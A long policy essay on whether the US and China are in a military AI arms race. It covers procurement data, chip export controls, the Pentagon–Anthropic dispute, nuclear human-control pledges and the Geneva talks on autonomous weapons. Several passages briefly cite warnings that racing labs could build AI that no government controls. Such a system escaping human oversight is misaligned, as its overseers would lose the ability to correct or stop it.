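China publishes no budget for military AI, so researchers count procurement notices. The PLA posts requests for proposals, which describe what it wants to buy, and award notices, which name the winners. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has built the best-known collections of both.

CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* (October 2021) identified 273 suppliers of AI equipment, most of them private technology companies founded after 2010. CSET's *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning* contains only 343 award notices from April to November 2020, some from the PLA and some from state-owned defence companies. CSET's later *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* uses 2,857 PLA award notices from 2023 and 2024, covering contracts won by 1,560 organisations, and studies in detail the 338 that won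 at least twice. Among those 338, state-owned companies and research institutions with old ties to the PLA took eleven of the top fifteen places.

The two results are less contradictory than they seem. Nearly four in five winners in the larger sample won only one contract, so many newcomers can win work while a few state firms win repeatedly. But the later study weakens the popular view that the Chinese military depends on start-ups.

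The second sample has about 119 notices a month, nearly three times the first sample's 43 or so, but the difference may not reflect real growth. The researchers drew the samples from different sets of buyers, and a change in search methods could produce the same increase. Counts depend heavily on the search. For *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025), the Dutch data firm Datenna searched more than 850,000 military procurement records since 2020 for two Chinese keywords that mean "smart" or "intelligent". It flagged 1,617 tenders, or about 0.2%. CSET found far more AI contracts in two years than Datenna did in more than five.

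Requests for proposals show ambitions more clearly. CSET's *Summary of “China’s Military AI Wish List”* covers thousands of them from the same two years (more than 9,000, according to Rescana's *Learning about China’s Military AI Wish List*). It looks at command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting, and finds that the PLA wants AI in every domain of war. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes more recent requests from Chinese units to install commercial language models from some of the country's leading AI developers, and says that earlier requests named DJI drones and Unitree robot dogs.

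All these collections have the same limitations. They omit secret programmes, which probably include the most important weapons. A notice for a smart security camera counts as much as one for software that controls a swarm of drones. A request may not lead to a contract, or the contract to a working system. Officers and salespeople also have good reason to call a product intelligent when Beijing has made intelligentization a goal. The notices are good evidence that Chinese units of many kinds want AI and are buying some, but they don't show what share of the defence budget it takes or what the PLA has given up to buy it.

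The Russian government publishes no total for military AI spending and keeps much of its defence budget secret. The best available figures are indirect and cover AI in general. Epoch AI estimates from customs records and production data that 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Russia and all other countries share the remaining 18% or so. This fits the view that Russia is not a serious contender in frontier models, but it is almost useless for judging Russian drones, because their small onboard computers add very little to such totals.

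### Is this an arms race?

In CNAS's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the analyst Paul Scharre argued that military competition in AI was real but was not an arms race. He wrote that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, and that military spending on it did not meet the scholarly definition of an arms race, which includes conditions about how fast spending grows and whether rivals are reacting to each other.

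He still thought AI was important. Countries might well be in a technology race, he wrote, and he cited the fate of those that industrialised late. Between 1830 and 1890, income per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany but rose only 7% in Russia. By 1914, Europeans occupied or controlled over 80% of the world's land. If AI works like this, military budgets are a poor measure of the race, because the advantage would come from factories and offices long before it reached the armed forces.

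The budgets since 2021 have weakened the first part of Scharre's argument. The $16.9 billion worth of unmanned craft that the Pentagon has requested are weapons, or at least carry them, and rivals could compete in numbers of drones as they once did in numbers of battleships. The spending test is harder to pass. A 44% rise in a year would count as unusually fast for any large military under most definitions, but AI and autonomy make up a small part of it, and Congress looks unlikely to approve most of that part in the form requested. Even the Senate's draft, which its sponsors call the largest annual defence investment in American history after inflation, comes to only 3.22% of national income, which they point out is well below the Cold War average.

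There is even less evidence that the two sides are reacting to each other. The Pentagon justifies Drone Dominance by "lessons learned from recent conflicts", which points to Ukraine and Iran more than to Chinese purchases. There is no reliable series of Chinese spending figures, so outsiders can't tell whether China buys more after the United States does. Scharre's verdict that this is not an arms race therefore still holds, though less securely than in 2021. The American request would meet the condition about speed if Congress funded it in full, but it would be an arms race only if China's spending surged to match and there were signs that each government was responding to the other.

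Scharre also warned that belief in a race could do harm even if there was no race, because it might lead governments to cut corners on testing. His worry seems reasonable, given that Hegseth's memo includes a board for waiving requirements.

### Selling chips to a rival

A government that believes AI will decide who dominates the world should not let its main rival buy the means to build it. American policy on this has gone back and forth. Washington banned sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and a year later extended the ban to slower versions that the chipmaker Nvidia had designed to comply. In April 2025 it restricted the H20, a still weaker chip made for Chinese customers. This caused a real loss, though to Nvidia rather than the government. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that Nvidia sold no H20s in China the next quarter, and that its revenue from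 the chip fell by $4 billion.

The administration relented on the H20 that summer. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the much more powerful H200, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The US government would be unlikely to allow sales on that scale in return for a share of the revenue if it regarded computing power as its decisive advantage.

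Supporters of the sales reply that chips create dependence. If Chinese developers build on Nvidia's hardware, American firms keep the market and the money for research, and Huawei loses the customers it needs to improve its own chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says that the controls have "already largely backfired", and that giving up a market the size of China makes no strategic sense. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument is consistent with the Action Plan's premise that the largest AI ecosystem wins. On this view, selling chips is one way for the United States to race. Both strict controls and generous exports then count as proof of a race, so we can infer little from the policy about how necessary its makers think a lead is.

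China declined much of the offer. By the spring of 2026 not one H200 had shipped, according to Tom's Hardware. American regulators insisted that Chinese customers use the chips only inside China, while Beijing had told its technology companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad, and the orders got stuck at customs. Beijing's choice is revealing because it held back China's own AI companies in the short run to make the country less dependent on the United States later. This suggests that Beijing considers AI a necessity over decades but does not expect the next two years to settle everything.

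The cost is large because the gap in computing capacity is wide. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate is based on satellite pictures, a model of how much power the cooling equipment can support, company statements and known details of the chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has the equivalent of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at a cost of about $6.4 billion. The $46 billion that the Pentagon wants for AI computing would pay for about seven such sites.

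The 7% figure compares two buildings, though, and the national gap is narrower. The United States leads China by about seven to one in Epoch AI's count of where computing power has gone since 2022. The gap would be wider without smuggling. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power, but the range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade records suggest that Malaysia may be one route. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

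Chinese production will not close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. AI processors need very fast memory, and Nvidia has 73 times as much available as Huawei. That ratio should fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese memory factories expand. But by then Nvidia is likely to get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte as Huawei, up from nearly three times now. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, it would reach about 11% of Nvidia's output.

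Chinese AI is still advancing. TechNode (2026) reports that the AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newest chips at its own site in Inner Mongolia, to run its models for users rather than to train them. Chinese firms can also narrow the gap by copying American models. Military uses of AI differ greatly in how much computing they need. A drone that recognises a tank runs on a chip the size of a coin, and export rules aimed at data centres will not stop it. The controls matter more for frontier models, and the requests for commercial language models suggest that the PLA will get whatever Chinese companies manage to train. This is the strongest argument for restricting chips even when the buyer is a civilian company. It is also why the decision to permit H200 sales is hard to reconcile with the claim that the United States is doing all it can to stay ahead.

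### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon got into a dispute with Anthropic, whose model Claude it was using in combat. Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, and Claude supplied all the language-model functions of Maven Smart System. During talks over a contract from July 2025, the Pentagon demanded the right to "any lawful use", the wording that Hegseth's memo had made standard. Anthropic refused to drop two limits that the Pentagon had previously accepted, which ruled out mass surveillance of people in the United States and fully autonomous lethal weapons.

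The Pentagon responded by labelling Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude within six months. The label obliged all Pentagon suppliers to remove Claude from the products they used in their Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged the label in court, with mixed results by spring 2026. CSIS reports that SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to provide their models on classified networks.

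The Pentagon appears to have damaged its own position in the race. It set out to remove the only frontier model built into its main targeting system while its forces were using that system against Iran. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, admitted that replacing the model was slow because connecting another to classified systems takes a great deal of effort. He said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor". If the Pentagon had been willing to accept almost any terms for the best available AI, two restrictions on uses it said little about needing would have been a small concession.

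The Pentagon has a reasonable case. A military cannot plan around a tool whose maker may forbid some uses of it, and Michael concluded that the department must never again rely on a single model. Generals would object just as much to a missile supplier who reserved the right to approve targets. If AI will be part of everything the armed forces do, they need control over it, and gaining that control may be worth a few months of disruption. The six-month deadline also supports this case, since it let commanders keep Claude while they looked for a replacement.

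But that defence depends on having enough time and other suppliers. The Pentagon acted as though it had both, and accepted a temporary loss of capability. Anthropic made a comparable choice when it risked its business with the whole federal government to keep two clauses in a contract. The company still works on frontier models, so it remains in the competition. But the dispute showed that one of the most important American developers was prepared to refuse some military uses, and that the government would rather find another supplier than accept the refusal.

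## What governments will and will not agree to limit

If no great power can restrain its use of military AI, agreements to limit it should be absent or constrain no one. The record so far is short and mostly weak, which is consistent with that, but it could also be weak because governments accept limits only where they give up little, or because they have hardly tried to agree on any. Distinguishing between these explanations requires looking at what each text covers, what the states concerned would give up, and which states refused.

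### Human control of nuclear weapons

The best-known agreement dates from 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). China's official summary made the same point, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

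The sentence covers only the decision to use the weapons. It leaves out the software that might detect incoming missiles, rank targets or recommend a reply. It doesn't define human control, and it gives neither side a way to check on the other. The two leaders also stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", but that phrase doesn't rule out anything specific.

A promise that the United States, Britain and France made in August 2022 is wider than the Lima statement. They agreed to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use. The word "informing" matters because a president may have only a few minutes to answer a warning of attack. The president still makes the decision, but if a machine produced the warning and the list of options, there may be little left to decide. The Lima statement doesn't deal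 with that problem.

The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the positions of seven nuclear-armed states.

| State | Statement | Position |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Report to a nuclear treaty conference, May 2026 | A human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions |
| China | Arms control white paper, November 2025 | Humans take "ultimate responsibility" and control all relevant weapons systems |
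| Russia | Report to the same conference, 2026 | Human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role" |
| Britain | Defence AI strategy, June 2022 | "Human political control" at all times |
| France | Joint paper with Washington and London, August 2022 | Human control of actions that inform and execute decisions |
| India | Statement in Geneva, February 2026 | Decisions "will remain under human control" |
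| Pakistan | Comment on a UN resolution | Supports human control and urges all nuclear states to endorse it |

These similar-sounding positions permit different things. Russia's position gives people a "decisive role", which leaves room for machines to play a lesser one. Under the Pentagon's 2012 definition, a person is "in the loop" if a weapon needs an operator to select and authorise each target. A person "on the loop" only supervises the weapon and can stop it. A government could describe either arrangement as human control.

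SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) also finds that states share no understanding of these terms. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association knew of no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle into practice. Russia opposes writing "meaningful human control" into international agreements because the phrase has no clear legal definition. That objection is reasonable, though a government that wanted to avoid limits would raise it too.

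Most states seem to give up little by making the pledge, because few leaders want to let a machine start a nuclear war. A state that fears a surprise attack on its leaders gives up more, because it could benefit from a machine that would retaliate without them. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and suggest that such automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. China's nuclear forces are much smaller than America's, so Beijing may have given up slightly more than Washington did.

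The American commitment has also outlasted the president who made it. Congress wrote a version into the defence authorisation act for 2025. The Trump administration repeated the policy in May 2026, in the wider form that includes informing the president, even though it has ordered officials to clear away obstacles to military AI. This shows that a limit can survive a change of government, at least where the armed forces had no plans to cross it.

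### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with five protocols on particular kinds of weapon. The CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

Support for new rules is broad. In an essay for the Kroc Institute at the University of Notre Dame, Peter Quaranto counts more than 120 countries in favour of a treaty to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Even more countries supported a General Assembly resolution on the subject, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The Assembly decides by majority and its resolutions do not bind members, so a government gives up almost nothing by voting in favour. Its vote is good evidence of its opinion but not of the limits it would accept.

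At the CCW's review conference in November 2026, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, urged delegates to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year.

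*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next. Løvold openly favours a treaty. Russia had already held up the conference on Monday by blocking its agenda. By Thursday evening the main parts of the proposal were all in square brackets, which mark disputed text. Some delegations wanted to "consider and formulate" instead of "negotiate", and to produce an "instrument or instruments" instead of a protocol. Another passage now suggested that the new text would mainly clarify existing law.

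On Friday the states that wanted a treaty began to make large concessions. At about two on Saturday morning the draft still contained a promise to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", but no longer specified whether the instrument would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Both phrases were gone by half past three, and states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

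A group of experts will continue drafting rules on autonomous weapons until 2028 and will recommend whether they should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) (in English, "No agreement to open talks on binding rules for autonomous weapons; drafting to continue until 2028"). The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* presents this outcome as progress, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) presents it as a failure and blames American and Russian opposition. Both views are defensible, since the talks continue but any state can still stop them from producing binding rules.

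CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weak text to the United States, Russia and other big arms producers, and the Jerusalem Post adds Israel. According to Løvold, Russia held out longest. Delegates said in the corridors that its chief negotiator claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Løvold does not mention China among the states that weakened the text. China may have been willing to negotiate, or may have seen no need to object while others did. Outsiders can't tell which under a consensus rule.

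Russia refused to start negotiations on autonomous weapons, even though it was not being asked to give any up and could have vetoed any wording. Agreeing to talks would therefore have posed almost no risk to its security, and if it was convinced that its rivals would cheat, it could have demanded inspections. Its refusal suggests that it doesn't want rules, perhaps because it is using drones of this general kind in a war. We would also expect this outcome if great powers cannot give up autonomous weapons, but the refusal is weak evidence about whether rules could work.

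The American objection to a treaty doesn't quite fit the inevitability claim either. Quaranto writes that the opponents, including the United States, regard discussion of a treaty as premature or unnecessary. If the United States thought rivalry made restraint impossible, it would more naturally object that a treaty was dangerous. Its stated reasons may not be its real ones, though.

The supporters of a ban are also biased. Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons and a hostile, much larger neighbour, told the conference that the convention's credibility depended on its decision about these weapons. A state in real danger can evidently want limits. But a country that expects to be behind in a technology loses less from a ban, and Quaranto notes that most of the opponents have invested heavily in autonomous weapons. States seem less likely to support a treaty when they would lose more by obeying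 it.

The leading military powers find voluntary texts easier to accept than treaties. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan all endorsed the "Blueprint for Action", the outcome of a 2024 summit in South Korea on responsible military AI. The document calls human control "especially crucial" for nuclear decisions but does not bind the states that endorse it. The Arms Control Association records no endorsement by China, Russia or India.

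If the pro-treaty states take the issue out of the CCW, as Løvold thinks they must, they could finish a strict treaty without Russian or American consent. Most of the world banned anti-personnel mines this way in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban, and a similar treaty on autonomous weapons might show much about what middle powers can accept without showing whether the strongest powers would agree to limits with each other.

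### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

After Xi's state visit to Washington in late September 2026, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The American side calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI in general, including systems far short of superintelligence. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, and analysts thought that the new working groups might stop disputes from escalating.

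A channel for warnings can prevent a war that neither country wants, for instance if one country's faulty system attacks the other's network, but it does not limit what either may build or how fast.

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, expected more from the next round. He said on 10 November that the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of the technology, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, and called this one of the trip's main achievements.

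AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent describing the agreement in several ways. He first spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Taken literally, that would forbid missile defences such as Iron Dome. He then spoke of "major military actions", and later said that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. This last version would require no change from either army, since neither is likely to begin a major operation without a person deciding to. It would also leave out most of what worries the treaty's supporters, such as a drone that picks out and kills one soldier.

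The Chinese account is more cautious. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should communicate more about AI safety and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but it mentions no agreement on military use. The accounts differed on a smaller point in September, when the White House said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China's own announcement, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), calls it artificial intelligence, as does the November article. American officials may therefore be describing some things as agreed when Beijing has merely not disputed them. Until both governments publish the same wording, the Lima statement is better evidence of a shared position than the Shenzhen one.

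The Shenzhen agreement is still surprising after the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic over fully autonomous weapons. The two positions are compatible if the administration mainly objects to others setting the limits.

Competition continued during the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". He has a point, since two rivals can compete hard over chips and still both prefer that no machine starts a war between them.

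### Slowing down without an agreement

A country can also restrain itself. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry, including the leading companies, to slow down. Such a slowdown would test the inevitability claim much more severely than a statement about nuclear launch, because the sacrifice would be large and a rival might not reciprocate.

Trump's answer, that whoever wins AI wins, depends on rivalry with China. When he agreed to the incident channel later in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent makes the security argument more explicitly, saying that attackers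 are already using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks and that the best defence is for American laboratories to keep their lead.

An older and more ambitious version of this view comes from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In 2024 it recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence before any other country. If the first country to develop it could dominate the rest, even a short pause by the leading country would be reckless.

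Rendall and colleagues take that possibility seriously and come to the opposite conclusion. They argue that a race would have three dangers. The United States might lose. Even if it didn't, uncertainty about who was ahead and fear of falling behind could lead to war. And laboratories that cut corners to finish first could build something that no government controls, and then it would not matter which country had won. They also think that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They recommend that Washington work on safety both alone and with others, and avoid provoking the race it fears.

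Both arguments therefore depend on an assumption about China. A slower America might be overtaken if China is already racing, but an American sprint could persuade Chinese leaders that they have to start if it isn't. China's five-year plan supports Rendall and colleagues' view but doesn't prove it. Xi's support for coordination doesn't settle the question either, because a country that is behind benefits when the one ahead slows down. Trump could find out more by making an American slowdown conditional on a specific Chinese step, such as admitting outside inspectors to large data centres. The case for racing would be stronger if China refused and weaker if it agreed.

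Rendall and colleagues see losing control of superintelligence as a danger to everyone, including whoever is ahead. Limiting drones means giving up a military advantage, while a government that delays a system it can't control may not be giving up anything it would want. But Trump and Amodei disagree about how large the danger is, and as long as leaders disagree about that, they will disagree about how much they would lose by slowing down.

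### Impossible, cheap or untried

The strongest evidence that limits are impossible is that no agreement takes a military AI system away from a great power. Verification is also hard. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting", and an inspector examining a drone cannot easily tell whether its software requires a person's order. This is a serious obstacle to a ban on autonomous weapons, but it matters less for nuclear launch, where a state has its own reasons to keep people in charge and may comply even without inspections.

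The idea that governments accept only limits that require them to give up little explains more of the record. It accounts for the nuclear statements, the incident channel, the Blueprint, and the narrow version of what Bessent says was agreed in Shenzhen. It also explains why the heaviest investors in autonomous weapons resist a treaty that most other states want. Such limits are still useful, because a ban on something nobody currently wants to do can matter later, when a frightened government might begin to want it.

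But we would see the same facts if governments had hardly tried to agree on limits. The United States and China made their first joint statement about AI and nuclear weapons only in 2024, and created their incident channel less than two years later. In Geneva, Russia and the United States prevented negotiations from starting, so nobody knows what serious bargaining over inspections or definitions would have produced. We also lack the most informative kind of case, because no great power has yet given up a useful military AI system.

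On balance, the record counts against the strongest form of the inevitability claim, that rivals can agree on nothing. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that they will not give up a military AI system they find useful. The Shenzhen understanding could test that narrower claim if the two governments define a "major" action broadly enough that one of their armed forces has to change a system already in service.

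## How analysts and companies came to call the contest unavoidable

Some analysts concluded that limits on military AI would fail when governments had hardly begun to discuss them. A writer in Defense One (2018) thought it unlikely that any major military would "tie its hands" over technologies so important and so fast-moving. The writer's reasons were that states did not trust each other and that verifying an agreement would be "challenging at best". The writer then turned to practical ways of reducing the risk. Those who later called the contest unavoidable gave the same two reasons, and several added that the prize was too big to let a rival reach it first.

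### The arguments and their reasoning

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that advised Congress and the president, gave official backing to the idea of an AI race. The commission, chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States was unprepared and that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. It asked for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties with commercial suppliers and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. The Pentagon's AI request more than doubled, from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but this was much less than the commission wanted. An ambitious rival and a slow government are reasons to compete, but they don't show that a country has no other choice.

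Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a stronger argument in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He thought it "strikingly plausible" that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental tasks, would arrive by 2027. Such systems could speed up progress by taking over AI research, and a lead of a few months might then separate a country with human-level AI from one with superintelligence. Whoever had superintelligence, he argued, could defeat even a nuclear-armed opponent. China could mount a serious challenge once its leaders understood how much superintelligence mattered, and so "the free world's very survival" would be at stake. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to secure its victory first and then offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference in return for rules against proliferation.

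*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) uses Aschenbrenner's essay as a source for what it calls the dominance doctrine, the belief that the first to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Aschenbrenner thinks agreement is possible only once it is clear who will win. His argument therefore depends on faster research leading to military dominance. If it did not, a few months' delay would do a country little harm, and the country would have much less reason to refuse to bargain earlier.

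In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in *Against racing to AGI*, 2025). The proposal had little immediate effect. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), the dominant view in American politics was still that the country should preserve a general technological lead over China.

Some prominent people who believed an AI race was under way still opposed the proposal. In March 2025 Schmidt, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, and the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that an American bid for exclusive control of superintelligence could provoke fierce Chinese retaliation, perhaps a cyberattack (Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*). Two months earlier, Wang had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America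 "Must Win the AI War".

Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, the company behind the Maven Smart System, makes the claim more about weapons than about AGI. In his 2023 New York Times essay, *Our Oppenheimer Moment*, he argued that the United States must press ahead with military AI, while acknowledging serious ethical concerns (McKay, *Palantir CEO Argues US Must Develop AI Weapons Despite Ethical Concerns*). Palantir went further in a manifesto that Fortune (2026) described in April. The company argued that the atomic age is ending, that the next era of deterrence will rest on AI, and that adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" about building such weapons. According to Fortune, the argument is aimed at technology workers who object to military contracts, like those at Google, which declined to renew its work on Project Maven.

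In a March interview, also reported by Fortune (2026), Karp took a more conditional position. He wanted Silicon Valley to agree on limits for domestic uses of its products but supported "wide license" for the Pentagon. He indicated that his view would be different "if we knew China and Russia and Iran wouldn't build them". If he means that, reliable inspections could change his mind.

Ferguson reaches a similar conclusion with much less enthusiasm. He credits Cold War arms control with remarkable success but thinks AI weapons are harder to control because 3D printers, drone designs, chips and open models are already widespread and easy to hide. Inspections would also be dangerous, since an inspector who saw a rival's systems could learn how to attack them. He expects the United States and China to refuse any limits on AGI while Russia, India, North Korea, Israel and several private companies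 have similar ambitions. He allows that the two governments could cooperate against terrorism and accidental war, and the nuclear statement in Lima and the 2026 incident channel both fit that exception.

His point about concealment is persuasive for drones but weaker for frontier models, whose developers need data centres large enough for Epoch AI to study in satellite pictures. He also lists Russia among the other contenders, which is odd because he says elsewhere in the essay that its technology industry is in ruins. If the two leaders are as far ahead as he thinks, they could agree on a ceiling well above anything Russia or North Korea could reach, and neither would have to worry about those countries for some time.

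Ferguson fears the race and thinks nobody can stop it. A writer for the Lowy Institute is gloomier, describing a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that AGI is unsafe but are even more afraid of the other side getting it first. Palantir and Wang, by contrast, treat the contest as a task for America to carry out. The investor Marc Andreessen, who opposes AI safety regulation, has called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". Aschenbrenner is in between: he urges speed but also asks whether the United States and its allies will avoid destroying themselves on the way.

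A reliable way to verify compliance with an agreement would remove most of Ferguson's objection to one, but it would do little to persuade someone who wants American dominance for its own sake. A writer for AI Impacts adds that many people may build AI very fast even when speed is not their best selfish strategy, because they may be wrong about their own interests. The number of competitors is therefore poor evidence that they had to compete, though whether the incentives do favor speed is a question for game theory.

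### What researchers have found in the rhetoric

Academics began to study this talk early. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of a race narrative from those of an actual race. Their short paper is a conceptual analysis of rhetoric that was then becoming common among companies and governments. They concluded that both the narrative and the race could encourage developers to neglect safety and could make conflict more likely. They also looked for ways of describing AI that would foster collaboration. They accepted that the talk had some basis, as laboratories were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had just announced its goal of global leadership.

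By 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was more critical. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* he compared the rhetoric of the race with the reality and concluded that the story of China racing to superintelligence to gain lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). He considers this claim about China a fiction, but finds it plausible that a leader in AI could at some point make its advantage permanent.

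Writing in The Wire China, he and the researcher Kristy Loke examined Chinese party resolutions, adoption policies, draft laws and diplomatic proposals, and found that economic development was at the centre of China's AI ambitions. They also found that most of the influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close, and saw no sign of major investment in a Manhattan-style project. In their account, the race to AGI is between American companies, which use the prospect of a Chinese AGI to justify it. Even so, they call some US-Chinese rivalry in AI "inevitable for now", but disagree with Aschenbrenner about what the two countries are competing for.

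Gilad Abiri, a law professor in China, found more race talk in Beijing than Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion might suggest. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Xi telling officials in 2018 to take the "high ground" in core AI technologies, and a scientist in *People's Daily* who called AI the "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers". Chinese regulators also dropped a general licensing requirement from their 2023 rules for generative AI, although they kept security assessments and strict content controls. Ó hÉigeartaigh may still be right about superintelligence, but Americans did not invent the wider idea that great powers compete over AI.

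Abiri mainly studies how people use the race to argue against regulation, drawing on hearings, speeches, Chinese official texts and the comments that AI companies sent to the White House before it wrote the Action Plan. OpenAI warned in its comments that state laws could undermine national security, and Google asked for a federal law to override them. Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a country gives up oversight now in exchange for a lead it can use later. He accepts national security as the goal and tests three assumptions that the bargain requires, rather than disputing the race metaphor.

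Abiri disputes three claims. The first is that a lead will last. He replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. The second is that regulation slows innovation, and he points out that environmental standards did not destroy the car industry. The third is that moving faster makes a country safer, but he expects weaker oversight to help propagandists, bioweapon makers and, eventually, AI systems that nobody controls.

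The first reply applies directly to AI, though a narrow gap on tests may hide a wider one in military use. The second is weaker because, as Abiri notes, much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, and a month's delay may matter more to an AI laboratory than to a car manufacturer. The third is mostly a forecast. Together, the replies make it hard to defend deregulation merely by mentioning China, but they do not settle whether a particular safety rule's benefits would justify the loss of speed.

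In an April 2026 paper on technology companies as power brokers, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim used newspaper advertisements, industry papers, lobbying campaigns and congressional hearings to trace who invoked the race narrative and for which policies. As one of them recounts in Transformer, it has been used to support opposite policies. Under Biden, it was used to support restrictions on chip exports so that China would not reach AGI first. Under Trump, David Sacks used it to argue for selling American technology as widely as possible. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Action Plan and tied every proposal to China, including looser copyright rules for training data. Opponents of a California safety bill warned in 2024 that it would "let China take the lead on AI".

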